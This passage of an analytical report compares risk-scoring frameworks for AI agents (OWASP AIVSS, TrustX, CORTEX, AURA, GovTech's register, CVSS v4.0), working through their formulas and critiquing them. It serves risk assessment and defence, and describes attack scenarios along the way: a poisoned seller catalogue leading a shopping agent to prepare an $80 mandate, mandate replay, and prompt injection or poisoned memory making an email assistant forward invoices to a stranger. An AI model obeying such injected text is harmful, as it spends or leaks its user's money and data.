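| Access control violation | 8.7 | 7.0 → 8.0 | 7.6 | 9.6 | 8.1 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 7.5 → 8.0 | 7.1 | 9.2 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| Orchestration | 8.3 → 9.4 | 6.5 → 9.5 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| Impersonation | 7.4 | 5.5 → 7.5 | 6.3 | 8.8 | 7.2 | 9.3 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 6.0 → 7.5 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 8.9 |
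| Critical systems | 6.9 | 5.0 → 7.5 | 5.8 | 8.4 | 7.0 | 9.2 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 1.0 → 6.5 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 7.7 | 9.7 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 4.5 → 6.5 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 5.7 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 4.0 → 6.5 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 7.1 |

All ten scores rose. In version 0.5, four were High, five Medium, one Low and none Critical. Applying the new formula to the old ratings would have produced five Critical scores, four High and one Medium. The new ratings account for the rest of the change.

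For goal manipulation, the new formula raises the score from 3.0 to 5.2, and the new ratings raise it to 7.1. For the supply chain attack, which change has the larger effect depends on the order. Changing the formula first raises the score from 5.0 to 9.4, and the new ratings then add only 0.3 points. Changing the ratings first raises it from 5.0 to 7.7. The formula has the larger effect in either order in eight of the ten scenarios, all except the supply chain and orchestration attacks.

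OWASP rated the supply chain attack very differently in the two versions, although the attack itself barely changed. In v0.5, eight of the ten factors scored 0, and autonomy and tools scored 0.5 each. In v0.8, six factors score 1, including opacity, on the grounds that the malicious library is designed to look genuine. OWASP evidently changed its mind about whether an agent's characteristics are relevant when the agent is the victim. Under the new formula, this change barely affects the score, because a flaw with a base score of 9.3 has so little room to rise.

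Two other changes between the versions complicate the comparison. Reliance on natural language replaced goal-driven planning in the list of factors, and the orchestration scenario became more severe. In v0.5 the attacker needed high privileges and did limited damage to the first agent, but in v0.8 low privileges are enough and every kind of loss is rated High. That raised the base score from 8.3 to 9.4.

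### Does amplification change the order of flaws?

OWASP claims that v0.8 can reorder flaws considerably. This matters because AIVSS requires ten more judgements per flaw than CVSS, and a team gains little from them if both produce the same order.

Ranking the ten examples in v0.8 by AIVSS score instead of base score swaps only one pair. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.98, where 1 means the orderings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

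The correlation for v0.5 is lower, at 0.73, almost entirely because the supply chain attack fell from second place to eighth. The correlation for the other nine examples is also 0.98. The attack's fall was the only large change of order in either version, and it depended on a set of ratings that OWASP later abandoned.

The formula can rank flaws in a different order from their base scores. A flaw with a base score of 5.0 scores 9.4 in an agent with a factor sum of 9, while a flaw with a base score of 8.0 scores only 8.4 in an agent with a factor sum of 2. Such reversals require agents with very different factor sums, and those in OWASP's ten scenarios only range from 6.5 to 9.5. A company that runs both a simple search assistant and an agent that controls its cloud servers would probably see more changes in order. OWASP also wrote the scenarios as illustrations, so they can't show how often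 the order would change in practice.

The result is less favourable when the scores are compared by band. OWASP's rule treats scores within a band as equal, so the bands help a team set priorities only when they separate one flaw from another. Of the 45 possible pairs among the ten flaws, the CVSS bands separate 36, the published v0.5 scores 29, and v0.8 only 21. A team that followed OWASP's rule would get less help setting priorities from v0.8 than from the base scores it started with.

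The choice of examples partly explains this. They describe OWASP's ten core risks, mostly in powerful agents and always without credit for defences, so high scores are unsurprising. A company's own list would include weaker agents and better defences, so its scores would spread out more. But a company whose agents resemble those in the examples can expect a long list of Critical findings.

### The Agent Payments Protocol study

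*Beyond the Mandate* provides a test outside OWASP's own examples. It examines Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets AI shopping agents make purchases using signed authorisations called mandates. Researchers from Ben-Gurion University of the Negev and the software company Intuit identified 48 threats and considered five ways of deploying the protocol. They used v0.5 to score each threat separately for every deployment it applied to, assuming that working attack code existed and that there were no defences.

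Eight of the 48 threats scored High in at least one deployment. The researchers then built demonstration attacks covering all eight, so the formula influenced which threats got the closest attention.

One of the eight threats is the poisoning of what a shopping agent reads before the user signs. In the demonstration, a user wants a camera for no more than $50. The seller's catalogue includes a claim that a purchase may need up to $80 of headroom, and the agent prepares a mandate with the higher limit. With help from two other weaknesses in the agent's setup, the user ends up authorising $80 with a valid signature, and the seller charges that amount. This threat has a base score of 8.3 and a factor sum of 6.5, which give a score of 7.2 under v0.5 and 9.4 (Critical) under v0.8.

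Replay, in which an agent uses a valid mandate more than once, is not among the eight. Its base score is 8.9, but under v0.5 it scores 6.3 (Medium) because its factor sum in the simplest deployment is only 4.0. Under v0.8 it scores 9.3 (Critical), and it would still be Critical if the agent scored half a point on one of the ten factors and zero on the other nine.

| Threat | Base score | Factor sum | v0.5 | v0.8, same inputs |
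|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned context before signing | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2 (High) | 9.4 (Critical) |
| Replay, one shopping agent | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.3 (Medium) | 9.3 (Critical) |
| Replay, several cooperating agents | 8.9 | 5.0 | 6.7 (Medium) | 9.4 (Critical) |

These conversions use the old factor sums, although v0.8 replaced the planning factor with one for natural language. The change makes little difference here, because whatever rating an assessor gave the new factor, replay by one agent would score 9.3 or 9.4 and the poisoned context between 9.2 and 9.4.

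All eight High threats would become Critical under v0.8, as would replay and possibly other threats that v0.5 rated Medium. With the researchers' multiplier of 0.97, a threat scores High under v0.5 only if its base score and factor sum add up to at least 14.4. The lowest v0.8 score for any such combination is 9.2 (a base score of 6.9 and a factor sum of 7.5), which is Critical.

The two formulas also treat conventional attacks differently. The researchers gave no points for non-determinism or self-modification to attacks that don't depend on a model's decisions, such as the theft of a signing key. This was sensible, but under v0.5 each factor point withheld lowered the final score by almost 0.5. Signing-key theft is not among the eight High threats, although a thief with the user's key could sign purchases in the user's name. Under v0.8, a low factor sum can't reduce a severe conventional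 attack's score below its base score.

Version 0.8 would, however, have obscured one of the main findings of *Beyond the Mandate*, which argues that the danger of a threat depends on how a company deploys the protocol. Replay is worse with several cooperating agents because they can all use the same mandate at once, so the paper raises the multi-agent factor from 0 to 1. This adds almost half a point to the score under v0.5 but only about a tenth of a point under v0.8, which rates replay Critical with or without cooperating agents.

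No simple rule converts scores from one version to the other. With the default multiplier and no mitigation, a flaw rated Medium under v0.5 could score anywhere from 6.4 to 10.0 under v0.8, depending on how much of the old score came from the flaw rather than the agent. Anyone comparing an old assessment with a new one has to recalculate the score from the original base score and factor ratings.

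## What do other frameworks count?

Other static frameworks assess different things from AIVSS, so their results can't be converted into AIVSS scores. TrustX assigns a tier to a whole agent, CORTEX scores one kind of flaw in one kind of deployment, and AURA scores a single action. A fourth framework, from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, lists risks to control and gives no overall score.

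TrustX places the email assistant rated earlier under AIVSS in the highest of three tiers. CORTEX scores prompt injection in the same assistant at 0.756 out of 1, which is High. AURA gives the assistant no score until a person or a language model has judged a particular action, and the GovTech list for the assistant changes with the thresholds each organisation sets.

### One tier for the whole agent

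*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) has an assessor rate twelve dimensions of an agent as 1, 2 or 3. The assessor also picks one of five autonomy levels, from L1, where the user directs every action, to L5, where the user can only watch. The ratings determine the agent's risk tier, which determines the recommended controls.

| Tier | When it applies | Examples of controls |
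|---|---|---|
| 3 (High) | Any dimension is 3, or autonomy is L5 | Outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators |
| 2 (Medium) | The highest rating is 2, or the average is at least 1.5 | Limits on behaviour, a kill switch, closer monitoring |
| 1 (Low) | Every dimension is 1 | Documentation, basic human oversight, audit logs |

Levels L3 and L4 can also lift a borderline agent from Tier 1 to Tier 2, but the rules don't define "borderline".

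The average can never separate Medium from Low, although Liu and colleagues include it for that purpose. An agent with an average of 1.5 must have at least one rating of 2 or 3, which already puts it in Tier 2 or above. The tier therefore depends only on the worst rating and the autonomy level. Of the 531,441 possible combinations of the twelve ratings, one leads to Tier 1, 4,095 lead to Tier 2 and the remaining 99% lead to Tier 3. Real agents aren't spread evenly over these combinations, but an agent in Tier 1 must still have no memory, no ability to write anything and no access to internal data.

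The next table rates the email assistant, with two values where the criteria allow two readings.

| Dimension | What earns a 3 | Email assistant | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No real-time oversight | 2 or 3 | It acts without asking, and the owner may or may not be watching |
| Decision scope | Decisions for the whole organisation | 1 | It decides only about its owner's mail |
| Temporal coupling | Continuous feedback loops | 2 | It chains steps together, such as search, write and save |
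| Action authority | Power to execute full transactions | 2 | It writes and sends messages |
| System reach | Access across domains or to third-party systems | 1 or 3 | It has one mailbox, but its messages reach other companies |
| Blast radius | Harm to the whole organisation or the public | 1 | Most of the harm falls on one owner |
| Persistence | Long-term memory | 3 | It keeps notes between conversations |
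| Reversibility | Irreversible or cascading effects | 2 or 3 | The owner can delete a note but can't recall a sent message |
| Control authority | Command of a fleet of agents | 1 | It works alone |
| Data sensitivity | Regulated data or the organisation's most valuable data | 2 | Invoices are confidential |
| Aggregation risk | Information combined across sessions | 2 or 3 | Its notes may bring together details from many messages |
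| Data egress paths | External routes out, or several tools | 3 | It can send mail to any address |

The total is between 22 and 27 and the average between 1.83 and 2.25, but neither affects the result, because long-term memory alone puts the assistant in Tier 3, as does its ability to send data to any address. The four uncertain ratings therefore don't change the tier. This is an advantage over AIVSS, where doubts about three factors could move a minor flaw's score by more than a point.

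The drawback is that useful changes don't affect the tier either. If the owner had to approve every message, they would see the thief's request before any invoice left the mailbox, but the assistant would stay in Tier 3 because of its memory. A version that could only sort mail into folders would also be in Tier 3 if it kept long-term notes.

Liu and colleagues apply the rubric to seven typical agents and place four in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. Some of the ratings conflict with the rubric's criteria. A purchasing agent gets a 1 for action authority, the rating for read-only or advisory systems, although it executes payments. The criteria assign a 3 to agents with that power, which would move it from Tier 2 to Tier 3. As published, it ranks below a decision support system that only gives advice but is in Tier 3 because it may read regulated data.

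For coding assistants, TrustX has an extension with three more components:

- a checklist of 20 capabilities, such as generating tests or managing dependencies
- four deployment models, from a tool that only suggests code to an agent connected to live systems
- 20 risk factors, including prompt injection, leaked credentials and modes that skip permission requests

The capabilities and the deployment model are meant to help the assessor choose better ratings, but they don't enter the tier calculation. The risk factors replace a general checklist that affects only the recommended controls. Recording that a coding agent can skip permission requests on a live system therefore changes the tier only if it also leads to a higher autonomy level or a higher rating on one of the twelve dimensions. The extension also conflicts with the core rubric on its simplest case. Under the extension, an autocomplete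 tool should be in Tier 1, but the worked example puts one in Tier 2 because the tool remembers the current session and can read internal code.

Liu and colleagues consider the objection that their rule is too strict. Their example, the software that Britain's National Health Service uses to take notes from conversations between doctors and patients, has high-risk features but saves a lot of time. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that an early warning gives developers time to add safeguards. The principle is sound for an agent that could do something catastrophic, but it works less well when a common feature such as long-term memory gets the top rating. If nearly all of a company's agents are in Tier 3, the tiers don't help it decide which to review first.

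### A score for each kind of flaw

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) scores a specific flaw in the email assistant, not the assistant as a whole. The assessor first chooses the flaw from 29 groups, such as prompt injection, training data poisoning and leakage of personal data. The groups come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. CORTEX is designed for AI systems in general, so it has no separate inputs for an agent's tools or memory.

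The calculation has five layers. One combines likelihood and impact, three add modifiers for the deployment, and the last simulates uncertainty. The core of it is two equations:

```
U = 1 − e^(−3 × (L ÷ 5) × (I ÷ 5))
score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R
```

L is the likelihood and I the impact, each on a scale up to 5. The number 3 is an adjustable constant that sets how steeply the curve rises. The other letters are modifiers between 0 and 1, and the paper supplies default values for several types of system. The closest match to the email assistant is a general-purpose chatbot or summarizer. With those defaults, prompt injection scores as follows:

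| Input | What it covers | Value | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | Likelihood 5 and impact 4, put through the curve | 0.909 | 0.35 | 0.318 |
| C | How sensitive the people and setting are | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.105 |
| G | Regulation and oversight | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.113 |
| T | Technical exposure | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.060 |
| E | Public access and reach | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.070 |
| R | Risk left after safeguards | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 |
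| Total | | | | 0.756 |

Scores from 0.70 to 0.84 are High, and Critical starts at 0.85. The assessor could also classify the invoice theft by its result, as leakage of personal data. That group has a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5, so the score is the same. No group covers a false rule planted in long-term memory. The nearest groups are prompt injection and training data poisoning, which both score 0.756.

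More than half of this score comes from the five modifiers, which don't depend on the flaw. They contribute 0.438 in a general-purpose assistant, so even a flaw with a likelihood of 0 scores 0.438 (Low). The worst possible flaw scores 0.770, so no flaw in such an assistant can reach Critical, however much damage it does, unless the assessor changes the modifiers. With the paper's defaults for a diagnostic assistant in healthcare, the same prompt injection scores 0.881 and becomes Critical.

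The curve also makes the most serious combinations of likelihood and impact stand out less, which is the opposite of what Muhammad and colleagues intend. It rises steeply at low values and flattens at high ones. Raising the product of likelihood and impact from 0 to 5 adds 0.451 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.041.

Likelihood depends only on the number of incidents in the database, so it is the same for every assistant. Prompt injection, with 42 incidents, gets a likelihood of 5 even in a deployment where no stranger can write to the system. A kind of failure that nobody has reported gets a likelihood of 0, and its impact then has no effect on the score. Two groups in the paper have a likelihood of 0, and both score 0.438, although one has an impact of 4 and the other an impact of 2.

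The published counts are hard to reconcile with the method. The paper describes sorting more than 1,200 incidents into the 29 groups, but the counts add up to 624. Under the method, the most frequent quarter of the groups, about seven, should get a likelihood of 5, but only three do.

The score accounts for safeguards through R, which ranges from 0.4 to 0.7 for a general-purpose system. If the email assistant's owner added excellent controls that lowered R from 0.60 to 0.40, the score would drop by 0.03 to 0.726, which is still High. In several places the paper's discussion says that a lower R raises the score, but under the formula a lower R reduces it.

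G has a more serious problem, because it combines how strictly the law regulates a system with how well its owner manages it. A system that EU law classifies as high-risk gets a high value, and so does an organisation whose AI management passes external audits. Since G adds to the score, a company could raise its risk score by improving its governance.

The last layer recalculates the score many times with slightly different inputs. Muhammad and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each of ten groups, varying likelihood and impact by up to 10% and the modifiers by small amounts. For prompt injection, the median score was 0.755, with a standard deviation of 0.012, and 90% of scores were at or below 0.771.

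This spread is narrow because the assumed ranges are narrow. An assessor who rated the impact of prompt injection as 3 instead of 4 would get 0.730, a change of more than two standard deviations. The simulation shows how the formula responds to small errors in its inputs, but not how large the errors are in practice.

### A score for each action

*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) scores one action at a time in its context. A developer can run it while designing an agent, or the agent can run it just before acting. The second use is close to live monitoring, but the score still depends on a description of the action, not on what happened afterwards.

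The action gets a score between 0 and 1 on each of several dimensions, such as consent, privacy and reversibility. If a dimension matters in more than one context, its score is a weighted average over those contexts. The overall score is then a weighted average of the dimensions, multiplied by 100:

```
score = 100 × sum of (weight × dimension score) ÷ sum of weights
```

In a sample set of thresholds, the agent acts on its own when the score is below 30, adds safeguards between 30 and 60, and refers the action to a person at 60 or above.

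The paper's example is a web agent about to submit a sign-up form with personal data on an untrusted site. Consent scores 0.80, autonomy 0.72 and reversibility 0.55. The overall score is 58, two points below the level that sends a case to a person. The agent therefore pauses, asks the user to confirm the email address and checks the user's identity.

AURA has no criteria for scoring consent at 0.80 rather than 0.60. A language model or a person chooses the number, so the published rules alone aren't enough to score the email assistant. The next table uses invented scores to show the arithmetic. It scores two of the assistant's actions on the five dimensions from the sign-up example, with equal weights. The second action appears twice because its score depends on whether the scoring model detects that the request came from a stranger.

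| Dimension | Reply to a hotel | Forward invoices, trick noticed | Forward invoices, trick missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Autonomy | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Reversibility | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cascading impact | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Overall score | 28 (Low) | 78 (High) | 46 (Medium) |

With a score for each action, the assistant could answer the hotel without asking its owner but would still have to ask before sending invoices. A single tier for the whole agent doesn't allow that distinction. But this protection depends on a model that reads the same hostile text as the assistant. If the message causes the model to score the transfer as one the owner agreed to, the score falls from 78 to 46, and the invoices may go out after a lesser check.

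Averaging can also hide a single severe danger. An action that scores 1.0 on privacy and 0.1 on the other four dimensions gets 28 out of 100 overall, and under the sample thresholds the agent would carry it out without asking first. Satta Chiris and Mishra partly address this with a second figure for how concentrated the risk is, which would be 72 out of 100 for this action. They recommend a closer look when the average is low and the concentration is high, but they give no cut-off, and the sample thresholds use only the average.

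The suggested weights make this worse for unusual actions. Universal dimensions get 50% of the weight, dimensions for the field, such as medicine or finance, get 40%, and dimensions specific to the action get 10%. A danger specific to the action can therefore add at most 10 points, which is too few to lift the score out of the Low band on their own.

AURA also stores past scores and reuses them when the same action comes up again. This saves time and makes results more consistent, but a mistaken score will repeat until someone corrects it.

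### A list instead of a score

GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* is also abbreviated ARC, but it is unrelated to TrustX. It separates baseline risks, which apply to every agent, from risks that come with a particular capability, such as running code or making payments. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) provides a register of 46 risks, each linked to recommended controls.

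The assessor first lists the agent's capabilities, which determine the risks to consider. Each risk gets two ratings from 1 to 5, one for impact and one for likelihood. The organisation sets a minimum for each rating, and a risk counts as relevant only if it reaches both minimums. The developers then adopt or adapt the controls for the relevant risks and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

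One of the paper's examples is a research agent that searches the web and writes reports. Its owner sets the minimum scores for a relevant risk at 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Prompt injection through malicious websites meets both. It gets 4 for impact because the harm could spread beyond the agent and damage the company's reputation, and 5 for likelihood because attackers need no access to the system and have succeeded in several real cases. Of the 38 applicable risks, ten are relevant, and these have 17 controls.

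The published figures contain errors. Two of those ten risks have numbers that aren't in the register. A second example, an agent that builds web applications, is listed as having 48 applicable risks, but the register contains only 46. An organisation can still follow the method, but it can't reproduce the examples exactly.

The register applies to the email assistant only under some assumptions. It has entries for prompt injection through websites, a computer's screen, and files or data, but none for email. If the mailbox counts as a data store, the entry for files or data fits. If the assistant belongs to a company's employee, its messages may also count as official communication. The table applies these assumptions to five risks. The ratings for prompt injection are the same as the research agent's, and the others are plausible guesses.

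| Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Minimum 3 and 4 | Minimum 3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection through files or data | 4 | 5 | Relevant | Relevant |
| Exposure of sensitive data | 4 | 4 | Relevant | Relevant |
| Poisoned memory | 4 | 3 | Not relevant | Relevant |
| Inaccurate promises in official messages | 3 | 3 | Not relevant | Relevant |
| Sensitive data leaking between memory contexts | 3 | 2 | Not relevant | Not relevant |

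Poisoned memory gets a lower likelihood than prompt injection because the attacker has to get the assistant to obey and then to save the rule. At the stricter minimum it drops off the list, although it is the attack that could leak invoices for months. Its controls would drop off too, including limits on what the assistant may write to memory, a filter on those entries and a log of where each one came from.

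Requiring minimum scores for both impact and likelihood also excludes rare catastrophes. A risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2 would not be relevant under either set of thresholds in the table, while a risk with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4 would be relevant under both. A hospital or a power company would need a separate rule for the worst impacts.

### What each choice gains and loses

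| Framework | What it scores | Does likelihood enter? | Do safeguards lower the result? | Can one extreme factor decide the tier? | Testing reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustX | A whole agent | No | Only if they change the agent's design enough to remove every 3 | Yes | Hypothetical examples only |
| CORTEX | One of 29 kinds of flaw in a type of deployment | Yes, from counts of past incidents | Yes, slightly | No | Simulation with assumed ranges |
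| AURA | One action in context | Not as a separate input | No, because AURA selects them after scoring | No | One illustrative case |
| GovTech | Each risk in a register | Yes, by judgement | Yes, if the assessor lowers the ratings | No tier, but one low rating removes a risk | Two worked examples |

A company can score a whole agent without knowing its flaws, so it can do this before buying the agent, when it may know little more than what the product can do. But the resulting tier doesn't help developers decide which flaws to fix first. Scores for individual flaws, which AIVSS and CORTEX both aim to provide, do help with this, but they leave out flaws nobody has identified yet. The GovTech register is a compromise, since it lists known problems for the assessor to consider and suggests controls for each one. It has no total score, so it can't show which of two agents is more dangerous.

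Likelihood matters because a team can't defend against everything. Leaving it out, as TrustX does, keeps a new kind of attack from looking harmless merely because it has no history. But it also means that an agent open to anyone on the internet can get the same tier as one that only three trusted employees can reach. CORTEX uses incident data to address this, but the data are counts rather than rates, so a kind of failure may have many reports because it is likely or because many people use the systems that can fail that way. The GovTech ratings can take local conditions into account, but they rely on the assessor's judgement.

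The frameworks differ most over safeguards. Suppose the company requires a person to approve every message that the email assistant sends. This would probably stop most invoice thefts, if the person reads the messages properly. Under TrustX, the assistant stays in Tier 3. Under CORTEX, its score falls by at most 0.03. Under AURA, approval may be required because of the score, but adding it doesn't change the score. Under the GovTech framework, an assessor could lower the likelihood of data exposure from 4 to 2 and take that risk off the list. AIVSS v0.8 gives safeguards the most weight, since a validated defence limits any flaw to Medium.

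Companies have less reason to add approval if it earns no credit, and a reason to exaggerate how well it works if it earns a lot. Recording the result both with and without safeguards would avoid much of this problem, but none of the four frameworks requires it.

The TrustX rule guarantees that one dangerous property shows in the result, but so many agents have such a property that the top tier fills up. Averages spread agents out more, but they let harmless properties offset dangerous ones. For example, *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) scores 13 open-source agents out of 100 on six inputs, including autonomy, the riskiest tool and weak governance. Seven of the agents combine high autonomy with high-risk tools, which the paper treats as a reason to review them first. Only AutoGPT scores in the High band, with 71.0, and the other twelve are Medium.

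None of the papers on the four main frameworks reports whether two assessors would reach the same result, or whether agents with worse results go on to cause more harm. Khoo and colleagues say that their framework has not been evaluated empirically. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret their rubric differently, and try to limit this with detailed criteria.

Dutta and Moharir tested their scores by scoring the same 13 agents with a second formula, based on penalties, and found a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two sets. The formulas agree fairly well on the order of the agents but less well on which band each belongs in, and the paper concludes that people need to calibrate the band boundaries. Dutta and Moharir wrote both formulas and applied them to the same descriptions, so any mistake in a description would affect both scores and could make them agree more closely.

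## How are factors and weights chosen?

The designers of these frameworks choose factors and weights mainly by expert judgement. Calculating weights from data would require a large set of flaws with measured true severity. NIST (2022) reported that no such "ground truth" was available even for CVSS, which is much older than any framework for agents.

Designers base these choices on judgement, which they collect in different ways. OWASP's AIVSS team chose the framework's values through discussion. For CVSS v4.0, FIRST asked experts to compare groups of flaws and calculated a ranking from their answers. Another OWASP project ranked risks by combining a vote with a count of incidents.

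### Discussion: the AIVSS values

OWASP weighted the flaw and the agent equally in v0.5 and called this "a deliberate design choice". The team chose a three-point scale for the factors because it expected simple ratings to be easier to repeat. It rated the ten examples by discussing which factors mattered most in each attack. These are reasonable starting points, but giving the flaw two-thirds of the weight would have been just as reasonable.

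Choosing scores by discussion becomes a problem when the same opinions are also used to check them. In AIVSS v0.5, OWASP says that the order of its ten core risks reflects their scores. But it also describes those scores as "adjusted to align with the specified risk ranking", so they can't be proof that the ranking is right.

The published v0.5 scores match the list almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.98. If the team had rated the factors without looking at the list, that match would have shown that the formula reproduces experts' overall view. But a poor formula could match just as well after an adjustment. OWASP could have avoided this problem by having one group rank the risks and another rate the factors without seeing the ranking.

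At least one rating changed during drafting. The worked example gives the supply chain attack a factor sum of 1.0 and a score of 5.0, but a later passage in the same document gives 2.0 and 5.5. In that passage, OWASP also says the sum could rise as high as 10 if real attacks showed that agents make this kind of flaw much worse.

In v0.8, OWASP says the list is ordered by experts' view of severity and no longer mentions adjusting the ratings to fit. The correlation between the list and the scores is lower, at 0.75, mainly because the supply chain attack is eighth on the list but joint third by score. The lower correlation suggests the team didn't fit the new ratings to the list, but it doesn't show whether the list or the formula is wrong.

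OWASP's reasons for individual constants better explain why a value is high or low than why it is that exact number. In version 0.5, the default threat multiplier of 0.97 represented a flaw with a working exploit that attackers don't yet use widely. Version 0.8 keeps the number but adds two reasons for setting it so high. Attackers can often write an exploit for an agent in ordinary language, without compiling code, and they can use AI agents to turn a published demonstration into a working attack. Both reasons support a value near 1, but neither explains why OWASP chose 0.97 rather than 0.95 or 0.99.

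OWASP may have borrowed the 0.97 multiplier from CVSS v3.1, which used it for functional exploit code. CVSS v3.1 used 0.91 for flaws with no proven exploit, and AIVSS v0.5 suggested the same value for them. AIVSS v0.8 replaced 0.91 with 0.50, a far larger change than any plausible correction to 0.97, and OWASP gives no reason for it.

OWASP calls its lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, a "provisional anchor". The designers agreed on it among themselves and plan to revise it as organisations report how well their defences work. OWASP argues that some risk always remains, but that would support a lower limit of 0.2 equally well. The exact value matters because 0.67 keeps every flaw with strong mitigation out of the High band, whereas at 0.75 six of OWASP's ten examples would still be High.

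### Comparison: how FIRST built CVSS v4.0

FIRST also relied on opinion for CVSS v4.0, but collected it in a form that could be analysed. The full system, including threat and environmental metrics, allows about 15 million vectors, far more than any expert could rank. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* therefore first sorted the vectors into sets of roughly equal severity, using five groups of metrics.

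| What the group covers | Levels |
|---|---|
| Attack vector, privileges and user interaction | 3 |
| Attack complexity and attack requirements | 2 |
| Harm to the vulnerable system, and how much that harm matters to its owner | 5 |
| Harm to subsequent systems | 3 |
| Exploit maturity | 3 |

Multiplying the levels gives 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 270 sets, which form 36,315 possible pairs. Experts compared two sets at a time and judged which was more severe. FIRST turned their answers into a ranking with Elo, the method chess federations use to rate players. Each comparison counts as a match, and the set judged more severe wins. The gap in points between two sets predicts how often an expert would judge the higher-rated one more severe. With the usual chess settings, a 100-point gap predicts that this would happen about 64% of the time.

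The ranking had no severity bands, so FIRST asked the members of its CVSS working group to mark where Low, Medium, High and Critical should begin. Five of the more than 30 members did so, and FIRST averaged their answers. It then assigned the sets in each band to that band's available scores, such as the 11 scores from 9.0 to 10.0 for Critical. Sets with similar Elo points share a score.

A final step separates flaws within a set. The worst flaw gets the set's full score, and the others lose a little according to how many steps milder they are. Suppose a set scores 8.6 and the next set down on the first group of metrics scores 7.0. A flaw a quarter of the way down the set on that group has a loss of 0.4 for the group, which is a quarter of the 1.6-point gap. If it is at the top of the set on the other four groups, the average loss over all five is 0.08. Subtracting that from 8.6 gives a score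 that rounds to 8.5.

This construction explains why changing a single metric can change the band. Of the two OWASP vectors that differ only in privileges required, the one that needs low privileges falls to the second level of the first group instead of the top level. This puts the flaw in a different set and lowers its score from 9.3 to 8.7. The 0.6-point difference came from the experts' comparisons of whole sets, and individual metrics have no weights in the usual sense.

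FIRST made some judgements before the experts compared anything. For example, the second level of the first group includes both a flaw that anyone with a basic account can exploit over the internet and a flaw that requires local access and high privileges but no action by another person. Because FIRST had already put both in the same level, the experts could not rate the first flaw as far worse, and the final step can separate them only slightly.

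Even a careful procedure of this kind can only show that a formula matches the opinions it was based on. NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation* (June 2022 draft) tested the version 3 equation, which NIST (2022) said had features that the specification didn't justify. It compared the equation's scores with the closest set of scores that fully agreed with the maintainers' recorded opinions. The average difference was 0.13 points and the largest was 0.40, against an acceptable deviation of 0.20. The equation therefore represented its maintainers' opinions fairly well, with some exceptions. OWASP could run the same test on AIVSS with a few dozen flaws and a panel of experts who hadn't worked on the formula.

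### A vote checked against incidents

OWASP's list of the ten most serious risks in applications built on large language models shows how a project can combine incident data with expert judgement, although the list is a ranking rather than a scoring formula. For the August 2026 edition, the project gathered records of 7,714 incidents and used automated classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. Practitioners' votes count for 75% of the ranking and incident data for 25%.

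Those figures come from ReversingLabs, a security company that interviewed the list's founder, Steve Wilson, and from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), which quotes the list. OWASP's announcement (2026) confirms that it tested expert opinion against thousands of real incidents but doesn't give the weights. The project's leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to override practitioners, but they did want the data to change a risk's ranking when the two disagreed strongly. This explains why votes get more weight, but it would also fit a 60 to 40 split.

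The vote and the data differed most on prompt injection and misinformation (false output that people or other systems act on). Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it was near the top of the incident record, and it rose from ninth to seventh. Prompt injection stayed first, although it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

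The published weights aren't enough to reproduce this result. If OWASP had averaged ranks, prompt injection would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, with lower scores meaning greater risk. The vote and the data agreed on disclosure of sensitive information, which apparently ranked second in both. It would have scored 2.0 and taken first place. OWASP must have combined the votes and incidents on some other scale, and that choice affected the order as much as the weights did.

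OWASP argues that prompt injection has a low count because security teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may well be true, but if low counts can be explained this way while high counts are treated as evidence of a serious risk, no count could lower the risk's rank. Records of blocked attacks would be a better test because they would show whether attackers were trying and failing or had lost interest.

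Incident counts also depend on who collects them. CORTEX, which sets likelihood from reports in a different database, gives prompt injection its highest rating. The two projects define their categories differently, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but a designer using only one source would choose very different weights depending on which it was.

The list offers some support for rating autonomy and tools, two of the AIVSS factors. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth place to third, and in this case the vote broadly matched the incidents. The list doesn't show how many points either factor should add, or whether they deserve the same weight as opacity.

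### Are equal weights good enough?

Equal weights have performed better than one might expect. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the case for them in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In one of his examples, the judgements of a University of Oregon admissions committee had a correlation of only 0.19 with professors' later ratings of their graduate students. An equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and the quality of the applicant's previous college had a correlation of 0.48 with the same ratings.

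Dawes's explanation was that experts are good at choosing which characteristics to consider but bad at combining them consistently. A formula treats every case the same way. Moderate errors in the weights also tend to matter little when the characteristics are correlated. For example, a student with high test scores usually has good grades too, so shifting some weight from one to the other usually changes the result little.

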